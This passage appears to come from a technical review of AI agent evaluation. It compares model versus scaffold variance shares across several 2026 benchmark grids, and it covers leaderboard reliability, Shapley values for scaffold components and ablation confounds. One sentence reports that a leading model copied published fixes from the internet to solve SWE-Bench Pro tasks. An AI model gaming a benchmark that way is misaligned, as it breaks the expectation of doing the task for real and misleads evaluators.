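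The same distinction affects partial eta-squared, a statistic that Zhang, Xu and colleagues recommend. It divides the interaction by the sum of the interaction and the error. When only run-to-run differences count as error, it is about 0.92 for their grid. This high value mostly reflects how closely the two rounds agree. They warn that the statistic runs too high in small grids.

### A grid where the scaffold hardly matters

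Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report the opposite ordering in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They repaired a harder benchmark of software tasks by dropping 89 of its 731 tasks and correcting 391, and they blocked the agents' internet access except for the connection to the model. They then ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on the remaining 642 tasks. mini-swe-agent gives the model only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files, and have no such time limit.

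| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

Dan and colleagues split the variance in individual results, each scored as solved or failed. The task accounts for 31.7 percent of the variance, the model for 2.65 percent, the scaffold for 0.29 percent and the interaction for 0.36 percent. The remaining 65 percent is unexplained.

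These percentages are much smaller than the 88 percent in the first grid, but much of the difference comes from the unit of analysis. Averaging over hundreds of tasks removes the differences between easy and hard tasks and most of the luck, so the model and the scaffold account for nearly all the remaining spread. Individual results still contain all of that variation. Either calculation works on either grid. At a success rate of 58.1 percent, a single yes-or-no result has a variance of 0.581 × 0.419, or about 2,430 squared percentage points, and the scaffold's 16.7 is 0.7 percent of that.

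| | First grid, averages | First grid, single results | SWE-Bench Pro V2, averages | SWE-Bench Pro V2, single results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | 88% | 0.7% | 9% | 0.3% |
| Model | 3% | 0.02% | 80% | 2.7% |
| Interaction | 9% | 0.07% | 11% | 0.4% |

A scaffold can explain a small share of the variation in single results and still have a sizable effect on the score. In the first grid, a share of 0.7 percent corresponds to a 10-point rise from the minimal scaffold to the full one. Gringras's share of 0.5 percent, also measured on single results, corresponds to a 7.3-point loss from one scaffold.

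The remaining 65 percent may also include part of the scaffold's influence. Each combination attempted each task once, so this remainder combines chance variation with cases where a scaffold suits one task and not another. With GLM-5.3, 15 tasks succeeded only in mini-swe-agent and 21 only in Pi, so the scaffolds' scores differed by six tasks but their results differed on 36. Some of those 36 results would have changed on a rerun, but estimating how many would require repeated attempts.

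Inkling accounts for 93 percent of the scaffold variance, averaged over models, in the SWE-Bench Pro V2 grid. It scored 7.5 points lower in Pi than in OpenCode. The only statistically significant difference among the six scaffold comparisons for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 is that Kimi solved 11 fewer tasks in Pi than in OpenCode. Part of that gap arose because Pi and OpenCode used a different version of a software component than the grader did, which crashed the grading of five of Kimi's runs in Pi and two in OpenCode.

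For these models the scaffold mostly affected cost. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent.

### The choice of models and scaffolds

The unit of analysis explains why the percentages differ so much in size, but not why the scaffold comes first in one grid and the model in the other. The order depends mainly on which models and scaffolds (the levels of each factor) the experimenters included.

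Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked three models that were nearly tied on a public coding leaderboard, with scores of 45.4, 45.3 and 44.6. They built three scaffolds to differ in exactly the features they expected to matter, and the minimal one lacks safeguards that most finished products have. Dan and colleagues did nearly the reverse, using three working products as scaffolds and models whose averages range from 88.5 to 97.1 percent. Two of those models are so close to 100 percent that no scaffold could help them much.

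Changing which models are included can reverse the result. If the first grid had a fourth model that scored 20 points below average in every scaffold, the ratio would drop from 7.8 to 0.23. The ratio for SWE-Bench Pro V2 is 0.22, and it rises to 0.81 without Inkling.

Real data show the same sensitivity. Wang and colleagues ran every combination of five open-weight models and five scaffolds three times on each of 107 medical tasks of four kinds, for 8,025 runs. They analyzed each run's average score, so differences between repeat runs appear as a separate share of the variation.

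| Tasks | Model | Scaffold | Interaction | Repeat runs | Ratio, five models | Ratio, three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculations | 73% | 5% | 10% | 12% | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Finding facts in long patient histories | 47% | 25% | 14% | 13% | 0.64 | 1.45 |
| Processing clinical data | 36% | 10% | 14% | 40% | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Work in hospital web portals | 73% | 10% | 9% | 8% | 0.23 | 0.19 |

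On the patient histories, the model matters more when all five models are compared, but the scaffold matters more with only the three that Wang and colleagues feature in their main results. The result depends just as much on which scaffolds are compared. With those three models, leaving out ZeroClaw, the weakest scaffold for each of them on these tasks, lowers the ratio of scaffold effect to model effect from 1.45 to about 0.9.

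Zhang, Xu and colleagues limit their thesis to "comparable frontier models" and don't claim that the 7.8 figure holds everywhere. But models count as comparable when their scores are close, so choosing comparable models guarantees a small model variance and makes the thesis partly true by construction. They acknowledge that leaderboard scores, which they use to judge comparability, also depend on the scaffold. They can still claim, more narrowly, that a developer choosing among nearly tied models will usually gain more from replacing a poor scaffold than from switching models.

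Their evidence from public leaderboards has a similar limit. On the original SWE-bench Pro, the top six models fall within 4.9 points of one another in a common scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.5 gains 9.5 points by moving to Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. This comparison makes the scaffold look more important relative to the model, because the top six models on any list will be close together and a company's own scaffold is a favorable choice for its model. On the same benchmark, Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied published fixes from the internet on 351 tasks that it solved, and that only 237 of those solutions held up when they blocked the site. If Claude Code had web access in the runs behind the 9.5 points, some of the gain may be from copying.

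### What a scaffold's share consists of

A variance share treats a scaffold as one thing, though it has many features. On the calculations and the patient histories, Wang and colleagues found that their five scaffolds differed more in how often the agent gave an answer than in how accurate it was on the questions it answered in every scaffold. This held in nine of ten pairings of model and task type. Answer rates differed by up to 54 points, while accuracy on the shared questions usually differed by 2 to 6. For these tasks, much of the scaffold's share therefore reflects whether the agent finished. A model able to answer correctly could still score zero because the scaffold let it run past the time limit.

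Wang and colleagues also built a simple scaffold in which they could switch off one feature at a time. On the web-portal tasks, removing the written plan lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score from 18 percent to about zero but did not change Qwen3.6's. Removing summaries of older history lowered Qwen3.6's score by 39 points on the same tasks. However, they had reduced the maximum prompt length to make the summaries matter, so the 39 points measure the effect of summaries when space is short. At the normal lengths, the five original scaffolds summarized anything in only 2 to 5 percent of runs, and an ablation would probably have found almost no effect.

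### The same models and scaffolds on four benchmarks

The choice of tasks can change the answer even if the models and scaffolds stay the same. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) crossed four models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, MiniMax M3, Kimi K2.7 and Qwen3.6) with four scaffolds (DeepAgents, OpenCode, Pi and Codex CLI) and ran each combination four times on every task. Its published averages allow the same decomposition as before.

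| Benchmark | Model | Scaffold | Interaction | Scaffold variance ÷ model variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench (customer services in several turns) | 86% | 3% | 11% | 0.14 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 58% | 13% | 29% | 0.48 |
| SWE-bench, 45 tasks (software fixes) | 34% | 34% | 32% | 0.99 |
| LOCA-Bench (planning with very long inputs) | 9% | 67% | 23% | 2.8 |

The ratio of the model's effect to the scaffold's effect varies by a factor of 20 across benchmarks, even with the same 16 model-scaffold combinations. On LOCA-Bench, Codex CLI was the best scaffold for every model. MiniMax scored 87 percent with it, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 76 percent, but scored between 13 and 24 percent with the other three scaffolds. On VitaBench, Codex CLI was the best scaffold for one model and the worst for two.

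In the software row, the ratio is near 1 but the interaction is large. The model, the scaffold and their interaction each account for about a third of the spread. DeepSeek beats Kimi by 26 points in Codex CLI and trails it by 17 in OpenCode. Unlike most of the reversals in the first grid, this one is too large for a few lucky runs to explain, even with only 45 tasks.

*When Agents Fail* includes a case that shows how hard it can be to tell whether the model or the harness is to blame. On ClawMark, a benchmark of office work spread over several simulated days, Kimi scored 12 percent in Codex CLI and 70 percent in OpenCode. Crashes can't explain the gap, because Kimi nearly always finished normally in Codex CLI. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues then looked for runs in which Kimi planned an action in its reasoning but never issued it. This happened in 40.5 percent of the runs in Pi, where Kimi also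 scored 12 percent, in 7 percent of those in Codex CLI, and in none in the other two scaffolds. The fault appears only where Kimi does badly, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason, because the affected runs in both Pi and Codex CLI scored almost the same as the unaffected runs in the same scaffold.

### Leaderboards with missing cells

Full grids are expensive, so most comparisons of many models have gaps. The largest attempt at a common system, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. The researchers found that earlier work had tested four or more of these models in the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks. They used a scaffold built for the specific benchmark in most cases, and on three benchmarks they also ran a general-purpose one.

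Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite large gaps from this leaderboard. On a short version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68 percent of tasks in a scaffold built for software work and 34 percent in the general-purpose one. The effect is real, but comparing a specialized scaffold with one that has to serve several benchmarks tends to make the scaffold's share of the score look large.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analyzed a later and larger set of results from the leaderboard, with 54 models (counting each reasoning setting separately) and 13 scaffolds. Across the nine benchmarks, the runs cover only 287 of 438 possible pairs of model and scaffold. On a set of competitive programming problems, the runs cover 13 models and two scaffolds but only 14 pairs, so only one model ran in both scaffolds. Any estimate of the difference between those scaffolds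 depends on that one model and on whatever information the statistical model can draw from other benchmarks.

Hardy and colleagues ask how reliably a leaderboard would rank models if someone repeated it with similar but different tasks and scaffolds. With $n_T$ tasks and $n_S$ scaffolds, reliability on a scale from 0 to 1 is

$$R = \frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_{MT}/n_T + \sigma^2_{MS}/n_S + \sigma^2_e/(n_T n_S)},$$

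where $\sigma^2_M$ is the variance of lasting differences between models, $\sigma^2_{MT}$ and $\sigma^2_{MS}$ are the interactions of model with task and of model with scaffold, and $\sigma^2_e$ is what remains. The scaffold's main effect is missing because a scaffold that helps every model equally leaves their order unchanged. Adding tasks shrinks every term that contains $n_T$, but $\sigma^2_{MS}/n_S$ stays. In these data, infinitely many tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.10, and on one web-browsing benchmark only from 0.148 to 0.153. To rank models, an evaluator in that position should pay for more scaffolds.

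The analysis does not settle whether the model or the scaffold explains more of the score. Across all nine benchmarks, the odds that scores vary more between models than between scaffolds are about even. But there is an 84 percent probability that the choice of scaffold affects which tasks get solved more than the choice of model does. This fits the SWE-Bench Pro V2 grid, where 36 results differed between two scaffolds but the total hardly changed. Both findings rest on two or three scaffolds per benchmark, and the intervals are wide.

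Two analyses of Terminal-Bench 2.0 also put the two factors closer together. *How good is your harness?*, a paper at the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, reports that an agent's developer gains about as much from choosing the best scaffold as from choosing the best model, and that some scaffolds work better with some models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey that draws on the benchmark's public leaderboard, rejects the idea that the scaffold alone explains the scores. These findings are compatible. The gain from choosing the best model or scaffold also depends on the candidates compared, since it grows with their number and with how bad the typical one is.

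### Model and scaffold as one unit

If the result depends this much on the pairing, dividing the credit between model and scaffold may be a category error, an objection that Zhang, Xu and colleagues discuss. Nobody uses a model without some scaffold, and a company that sells an agent tunes the two together. The reliability figures also support the objection. Hardy and colleagues find that the leaderboard ranks fixed pairs of model and scaffold with a reliability between 0.935 and 0.994, against 0.148 to 0.841 for the models alone. Dan and colleagues report their main results for whole systems, meaning a model with its reasoning setting and its scaffold. Their top entry, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, scores 99.4 percent, and Kimi K3 in mini-swe-agent scores 97.5 percent. The table gives no way to attribute this 1.9-point difference to the models.

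Zhang, Xu and colleagues reply that the objection describes deployment correctly but does not fit how people use the scores. Readers treat a benchmark result as a ranking of models and use it to decide which model to buy or fund, so the evidence has to be about models. Hardy and colleagues take a more neutral view, in which the interaction between model and scaffold is signal if the evaluation is of the pair and noise if it is of the model alone. Evaluators therefore have to state which one they are studying before they compute anything.

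The reply recommends one of two designs. A locked design runs every model in the same scaffold, which gives a clean ranking for that scaffold only. A factorial design runs at least two models in at least two scaffolds on the same tasks. With either design, Zhang, Xu and colleagues want a "Harness Card" published with every score. It would list the limits on time and steps, the tools and their error messages, what the scaffold keeps in the prompt, when it retries or stops, what it logs, how it checks answers, and what it permits the agent to do. The card lets a reader see when two scores come from different arms, which is the minimum for any comparison, but it doesn't separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

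For hazardous capabilities, the model and scaffold should be evaluated as a pair if the company offers only a finished agent. If outsiders can reach the model itself, they will supply scaffolds that the evaluators never tried. The tested scaffolds are then a sample from a larger set, and the interaction between model and scaffold measures how badly a result from one scaffold could mislead. The decision doesn't depend on a variance share in either case, because two models can score very differently in the scaffold that matters even if the choice of model explains 9 percent of the variance across the grid.

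## All 32 combinations of five components, with Shapley shares

A grid of models and scaffolds swaps whole scaffolds, so it doesn't show which parts of a good scaffold improve performance. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Ming Liu of Amazon tested all 32 combinations of five common scaffold components, with each component either on or off. Liu published the score of every combination for two models, so anyone can recompute the components' effects and check the conclusions.

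### Five blocks of instructions

Each component is a block of text in the model's instructions, a few hundred characters long. The planning block tells the model to plan its search for information before each action. The tool block describes commands for searching, looking up a keyword and submitting an answer. The memory block tells the model to keep track of confirmed and missing facts, and the reasoning block tells it to reason in a set order, from evidence to next step. The reflection block tells the model to check after each observation whether it is getting closer to the answer.

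The main benchmark was HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article. Its score, F1, measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Every arm got the same 100 questions and at most four steps per question. The table gives all 32 scores for Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters, and for a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family.

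| Other components present | 8B, no tools | 8B, tools | 70B, no tools | 70B, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.047 | 0.284 | 0.101 | 0.369 |
| Planning | 0.010 | 0.204 | 0.070 | 0.399 |
| Memory | 0.075 | 0.180 | 0.119 | 0.412 |
| Reasoning | 0.099 | 0.217 | 0.100 | 0.391 |
| Reflection | 0.050 | 0.212 | 0.079 | 0.441 |
| Planning, memory | 0.000 | 0.178 | 0.051 | 0.347 |
| Planning, reasoning | 0.034 | 0.147 | 0.059 | 0.380 |
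| Planning, reflection | 0.037 | 0.160 | 0.090 | 0.404 |
| Memory, reasoning | 0.042 | 0.183 | 0.043 | 0.400 |
| Memory, reflection | 0.068 | 0.204 | 0.104 | 0.431 |
| Reasoning, reflection | 0.054 | 0.271 | 0.110 | 0.441 |
| Planning, memory, reasoning | 0.016 | 0.210 | 0.104 | 0.429 |
| Planning, memory, reflection | 0.032 | 0.142 | 0.059 | 0.383 |
| Planning, reasoning, reflection | 0.049 | 0.254 | 0.085 | 0.434 |
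| Memory, reasoning, reflection | 0.044 | 0.213 | 0.118 | 0.405 |
| All four | 0.027 | 0.210 | 0.096 | 0.372 |

### Four measures of each component

For the 8B model, adding tools to the bare arm raises the score from 0.047 to 0.284, an addition effect of 0.237. Removing tools from the full agent lowers the score from 0.210 to 0.027, a removal effect of 0.183. The 16 arms with tools average 0.204 and the 16 without average 0.043, a main effect of 0.162 when calculated from the unrounded averages.

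With five components, the easiest way to compute a component's Shapley value is to find its average gain at each position in the order of addition, then average those five numbers. The positions get equal weight because, in a random order, a component is equally likely to be added at any of them.

| Components already present | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from adding tools | 0.237 | 0.145 | 0.151 | 0.170 | 0.183 | 0.177 |
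| Gain from adding planning | −0.037 | −0.058 | −0.032 | −0.017 | −0.003 | −0.029 |

The same calculation for every component gives the next table.

| Component | Addition effect | Removal effect | Main effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 0.237 | 0.183 | 0.162 | 0.177 |
| Reasoning | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.012 | 0.028 |
| Reflection | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Memory | 0.028 | −0.044 | −0.019 | −0.016 |
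| Planning | −0.037 | −0.003 | −0.033 | −0.029 |
| Sum | 0.283 | 0.204 | 0.127 | 0.164 |

Apart from rounding, the Shapley values add up to the total gain of 0.210 − 0.047 = 0.163, as they should.

Planning lowers the score in 15 of its 16 comparisons, but an ablation of the full agent would nearly miss this because removing planning changes the score by only 0.003. A single comparison is even more misleading for memory, which helps the bare model but hurts the full agent. A developer would keep memory after testing additions to the bare model but drop it after testing removals from the full agent.

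The tools' Shapley value exceeds their main effect because the two averages weight the same 16 comparisons differently. The main effect weights them all equally. The Shapley value puts 40 percent of its weight on two comparisons that show some of the larger gains: adding tools to the bare arm and removing them from the full agent. A lucky or unlucky run in any of the four arms in these comparisons therefore moves the Shapley value a good deal.

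Liu reports that tools capture 70 percent of the scaffold's total value, taking that total as 0.254, the sum of the absolute values of the five Shapley shares. The actual gain is 0.163, and the tools' share of it is 109 percent because planning and memory reduce the gain. As in the computer trial with novices, negative shares make percentages misleading, so it's better to report each share in points.

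### Ten seeds instead of one

The 32-arm tables come from a single seed, the number that starts a program's random choices, and changing the seed changes the scores. Liu reran some of the 8B arms with ten seeds and lists mean scores for eleven of those arms, all with tools. The score for tools alone fell from 0.284 with one seed to a mean of 0.233 with ten, and the full agent's score fell from 0.210 to 0.177. The table shows how averaging over ten seeds changes the effect of adding a component.

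| Component added | Already present | One seed | Ten seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Tools | −0.080 | −0.011 |
| Memory | Tools | −0.104 | −0.006 |
| Reasoning | Tools | −0.067 | −0.018 |
| Reflection | Tools | −0.072 | −0.040 |
| Reasoning | Tools, reflection | +0.059 | +0.027 |
| Reflection | Tools, reasoning | +0.054 | +0.005 |
| Reflection | Tools, planning, reasoning | +0.107 | −0.011 |
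| Memory | Tools, planning, reasoning | +0.063 | 0.000 |

With ten seeds, reflection is the only component that clearly lowers the score of a tools-only agent (p = 0.008). With one seed, four components each seem to lower it substantially, but all four are compared with the same tools-only arm, and that arm had a lucky run, which made each component look harmful. Memory's apparent loss of 0.104 with one seed almost disappears with ten.

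A single arm's score typically varies by about 0.04 between seeds, and the scores of the 16 arms with tools in the one-seed table also have a standard deviation of 0.04. Some of the variation between seeds probably affects all arms alike and cancels out of comparisons, so the differences between arms may not all be due to chance. Still, the one-seed table is a poor guide to the real order of the tool arms. The arm with everything except memory ranked third of the 16 in that table but last of the eleven in the ten-seed means.

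In every setting Liu tested, some smaller set of components matches or beats the full agent. This is close to guaranteed in a one-seed table, because if all 16 arms with tools were equally good, the full agent would come first only one time in 16. The ten-seed comparison is better evidence. Tools alone beat the full agent in eight of ten seeds, by 0.056 on average (p = 0.023), and the result is still barely significant without the seed that suggested the comparison (p = 0.046). So the four extra blocks probably hurt the 8B model, though the one-seed table exaggerates the harm from each of them.

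### Reasoning and reflection together

The most interesting interaction is among tools, reasoning and reflection. (The abstract calls the trio tool use, self-reflection and retrieval, apparently a misreading of the abbreviations SR and R.) Adding only reasoning to an agent with tools lowers its score by 0.067, and adding only reflection lowers it by 0.072. If these losses were additive, an agent with all three components would score 0.145, but it scored 0.271.

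The three-way surplus is the interaction of reasoning and reflection with tools, minus the same interaction without tools:

$$\underbrace{(0.271-0.217-0.212+0.284)}_{0.126}\;-\;\underbrace{(0.054-0.099-0.050+0.047)}_{-0.048}\;=\;0.174.$$

Liu gives a "synergy" of 0.175, computed from unrounded scores. Liu explains it by a comparison with 0.145, but that comparison accounts for only 0.126. The other 0.048, over a quarter of the total, comes from the arms without tools, where the model gets almost nothing right (scores between 0.047 and 0.099) and reasoning and reflection happen to help less together than apart.

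The larger part shrinks with more seeds. The interaction of reasoning and reflection given tools, calculated from the ten-seed means, is 0.220 − 0.215 − 0.193 + 0.233 = 0.045, about a third of 0.126. If the four means are independent, its standard error is about 0.022, so the effect is barely distinguishable from zero. The paper reports no ten-seed means for the arms without tools, so the other part can't be updated.

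This is roughly what we should expect when someone picks the largest of many noisy interactions and then reports its size. Liu resampled the 100 questions and got a 95 percent interval from 0.004 to 0.352, but resampling doesn't correct for having picked the largest interaction. Liu does call the finding exploratory and says it needs confirmation with more seeds. The same surplus is about 0.01 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and the table gives −0.054 for the 70B model, so it didn't reappear in either of the two places where it could be checked.

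### The same component in another model

Adding reflection to tools lowers the 8B model's score by 0.072 and raises the 70B model's by the same amount, though the equal size is a coincidence. With ten seeds, the 8B loss remains but is smaller, at 0.040. The 70B gain comes from one seed on a compressed version of the model. Tools alone also had one of the lowest scores among the 70B arms with tools, so part of the gain may reflect an unluckily low baseline.

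The Shapley value does not show this reversal. For reflection it is 0.004 at 8B and −0.001 when calculated from the published 70B scores, so someone reading only the shares would conclude that reflection does nothing in either model. Both values average over arms that a developer would consider and arms that have no tools. At 70B, adding reflection to the other four components lowers the score by 0.057, which cancels most of the gains from adding it in other combinations.

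The table also shows the effect of changing the model while keeping the scaffold the same. Replacing the 8B model with the 70B one adds 0.054 with no components, 0.085 with tools, 0.162 with all five components, and 0.229 with tools and reflection. The gain with tools and reflection is about four times the gain with no components.

Liu sees a trend in which extra components hurt stronger models less. The gap between the best arm and the full agent is 32 percent for Llama 8B, 19 percent for Llama 70B and close to zero for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose eight tested arms all scored between 0.395 and 0.398. That narrow range conflicts with Liu's report that adding memory lowered Haiku's score by 5 percent in one comparison, a drop of about 0.02.

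Components can still hurt performance when the model is newer and stronger. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added components to a minimal scaffold for Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had to write whole software projects from scratch. The components were working software rather than written advice. The table gives the change in score on a 100-point scale.

| Added to the minimal scaffold | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
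|---|---|---|
| File tools | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Task-specific subagents | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| Compression of older context | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| All components | +7.37 | +6.21 |

Planning and written skills brought smaller gains, and general-purpose subagents (helpers that the main agent calls for part of the job) made both models worse. Here the full scaffold beats each component alone, the opposite of Liu's result for the 8B model. But Hu and colleagues ran only single additions and the complete set. Two of the components do harm on their own, so a scaffold without them might beat the complete one, though no arm tests this. Without the missing arms, we also can't tell why the separate gains from file tools and task-specific subagents add up to 10.5 points for Qwen, more than the 7.4 points from the full set. The two may overlap, or the harmful components may lower the total.

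The measured effect of memory varies most across studies. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), removing an agent's scratchpad affected Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller Gemma 4 31B differently, while removing reasoning lowered both models' scores on both measures. Gemma may have used the scratchpad to make up for the missing reasoning, which would make the scratchpad and reasoning partial substitutes.

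### What 92 percent of the variance means

Liu draws two conclusions that are hard to reconcile. Liu concludes that developers can judge each component independently, based on a regression in which each component adds a fixed amount to the score regardless of which others are present. This regression explains 92 percent of the variance among the 8B model's 32 scores. Adding a term for each of the ten pairs raises this to 94 percent but makes predictions for left-out combinations worse. Liu also concludes that no single ranking of components can be reliable, because a component's effect often changes sign from one combination to another.

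Tools account for almost all of the 92 percent. In a full factorial design, the components' shares of the explained variance don't overlap, and a regression using only whether an arm has tools already explains 86 percent. The other four components add 5 or 6 points between them. Among the 16 arms that have tools, which are the only ones a developer would choose from, the fixed amounts for those four components explain just 37 percent of the variance. The regression shows that arms with tools beat arms without, but it is little help in deciding which other components to include.

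Liu's 92 percent is higher than the 72 and 77 percent that Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, got from regressions on parts of a prompt for arithmetic problems. Liu takes the difference as a sign that scaffold components behave more systematically than parts of a prompt. But such figures depend on what the experimenters chose to vary, as in the grids of models and scaffolds, and removing tools from Liu's list would drastically lower the 92 percent.

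The remaining 63 percent of the variance among the tool arms is either interaction or noise. The evidence for interaction is that some components raise the score in one combination and lower it in another, but most of these reversals are weak evidence. Liu's leading example is reasoning, which lowers the score by 0.068 when added to tools but raises it by 0.094 when added to tools, planning and reflection. That gain comes from a score of 0.254, which fell to 0.170 with ten seeds. In the one-seed table, reflection changes the score by −0.072 with tools alone and by +0.107 with tools, planning and reasoning, but both changes are negative in the ten-seed means. One reversal does hold with ten seeds. Reasoning still lowers the score slightly with tools alone (−0.018) and raises it slightly alongside reflection (+0.027).

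Liu also tested submodularity, which holds if a component's gain never grows as other components are added to the scaffold. It failed in 183 of 325 comparisons (56 percent, with an interval of 43 to 66 percent), a rate compatible with a coin flip. None of the 20 largest failures is significant after correcting for the number of tests.

The pairwise terms are consistent with this. Assigning each of the five components a fixed amount leaves 8.4 percent of the variance unexplained, with 26 degrees of freedom. The ten pairwise terms explain 2.1 points of that, less than the roughly 3.2 points (10/26 of 8.4) that ten terms would explain on average if the remainder were pure noise.

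The independence claim and the sign-change claim both go further than the data support. The experiment is too noisy to show that components are independent, because it would miss moderate interactions, and it can't establish many particular reversals either. For the 8B model, it does establish that tools matter far more than any other component and that planning rarely helps.

Single-component judgments could mislead a developer who starts with tools, adds whichever component raises the score most, and stops when nothing helps. In all three sweeps, though, this procedure reaches the best or joint best arm. On GSM8K, Liu's scores rise from 22 percent of problems solved with tools alone to 33 percent with reflection added, and to 43 percent with reasoning added as well, the highest of all the arms. These scores contradict Liu's statement that the procedure would stop at tools alone because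 every single addition hurts. On HotpotQA, it stops at tools for the 8B model and at tools with reflection for the 70B model. The procedure could still fail elsewhere.

Stronger evidence of interaction comes from agents that work over longer periods. In *AgentSpec* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 mini ran a simulated delivery business with different combinations of reasoning and memory. Replacing a basic memory with a more structured one raised hourly profit from 8.54 to 30.67 under one style of reasoning and from 6.18 to 26.78 under a second, but the benefit was weaker and less regular under a third, plain step-by-step reasoning. Each figure averages only three runs, but a gain that more than triples profit is unlikely to be noise. A four-step question task makes little use of memory, so Liu's near-zero effects for memory and planning may not carry over to long tasks, as Liu acknowledges.

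A component might also change an agent's behavior consistently but affect its success irregularly. Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, measured how likely agents are to choose the actions in a set of recorded runs. The shifts caused by separate scaffold components added up approximately, with an accuracy that varied by component and environment. But the final score depends on crossing a threshold, such as finding the right article before the steps run out, and two shifts that are each too small to cross it can do so together.

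### What the tool switch turns on

The most important number in the study, 0.177 for tools, has a flaw that more seeds won't fix. The tool block describes the search commands and also the command for submitting an answer. Arms without tools have no stated way to hand in an answer, so some of them may have lost points for answers that the model knew. Write $F$ for the submission command and $Q$ for the search commands. The addition effect of the tool block is then

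$$v(FQ)-v(\varnothing)=\big[v(F)-v(\varnothing)\big]+\big[v(FQ)-v(F)\big],$$

where only the second bracket is the value of searching. Liu never ran an arm with $F$ alone, and says that the tools' Shapley value reflects both the tools and the access to the submission protocol.

On GSM8K, the Shapley values are 0.194 for tools, 0.065 for reflection, 0.023 for reasoning, 0.015 for memory and −0.057 for planning. They sum to 0.240, which is the full agent's score, so the bare arm must have scored about zero. The 8B model very likely can solve at least one grade-school problem in a hundred, so it probably often worked out an answer that the scorer didn't count. Much of the tools' share on this benchmark therefore probably comes from the submission command.

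The submission command also affects the interactions. One question in the reflection block is whether it is time to submit, but only the arms with tools have a command for doing so, so part of any interaction between tools and reflection comes from the wording of the prompts. Liu could easily fix this by giving all 32 arms the submission command and switching only the search commands on and off.

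One of Liu's control experiments seems to have the same problem. To check whether extra components hurt only because they lengthen the prompt, Liu replaced them with meaningless padding of the same length. The arm with two real components scored 0.198, and the padded arm scored 0.031, which is below the bare arm's 0.047. The padding apparently replaced the tool block too, so the comparison mostly shows again that tools matter. Keeping the tool block and padding only the rest would test the effect of length.

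Switching on a component also adds specific wording at a specific place in the prompt, so the measured effect of "planning" in this study is the effect of one paragraph in one position. When Liu paraphrased the prompts in three ways, tools alone beat the full agent each time, but the rankings of six arms agreed only weakly between versions (rank correlations of 0.14 to 0.49). In a small test of order, the best arrangement of the planning and tool blocks scored 62 percent higher than the worst.

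Better-controlled experiments can have a similar flaw. Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, tested GPT-5.2 on translating 400 graduate-level theorems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. They switched three tools on and off in a full factorial design: a smaller model trained for such translations, a search for definitions, and feedback from the Lean compiler. They kept the general instructions the same in every arm. The table gives the percentage of theorems translated faithfully.

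| Other tools | Without compiler | With compiler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.75 | 61.25 |
| Expert model | 24.50 | 58.75 |
| Search | 33.00 | 62.00 |
| Expert model and search | 36.00 | 60.50 |

The expert model adds 4.75 points to the bare arm but lowers the score by 1.5 when added to the other two tools. This is another apparent change of sign, but the expert model's main effect is 0.9 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 4.0, and its effect may well be zero in every arm. Search adds 13 points without the compiler and less than 1 with it. This overlap is large enough to trust, and it makes sense because the compiler's error messages contain most of what a search would find.

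The bare arm, however, is a single reply from GPT-5.2, while every other arm runs the model in a loop of up to 24 steps. Adding any first tool therefore also adds the loop. Even without tools, a model with several turns can reread and correct its own draft, although Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues argue that such a loop amounts to a single reply. If the loop alone were worth 4 points, the expert model's addition effect would be less than 1 point. The removal effects don't have this problem, because both arms in each comparison include the loop.

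When an ablation removes more than the intended component, the extra components are usually ones that depend on it. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), removing a scaffold's ledger for a small Qwen model also removed a gate and a checkpoint that rely on the ledger, so the measured loss is the effect of removing all three. Components with the same name can also have different functions for different models. The "controller" that *Learning Meta-Skills for Agent Harness Design in Test-Time AI4AI* (2026) ablates may order the experiments for one model and manage submissions for another, which makes the losses hard to compare.

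Switching on a component may also have no effect on what the agent does. *Real Computation or Merely Naming?* (2026) audited 25 modules with names borrowed from theories of the mind in one agent system, and found that the values computed by 18 of them never reached the system's output. None of the other seven influenced what the agent did next. A factorial experiment on those modules would assign each a share near zero, apart from noise, and a reader might take this as evidence that such functions don't help agents. Reading the code before running the experiment would have shown that the modules couldn't affect the agent's behavior.

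## Shapley shares when the off position is another model

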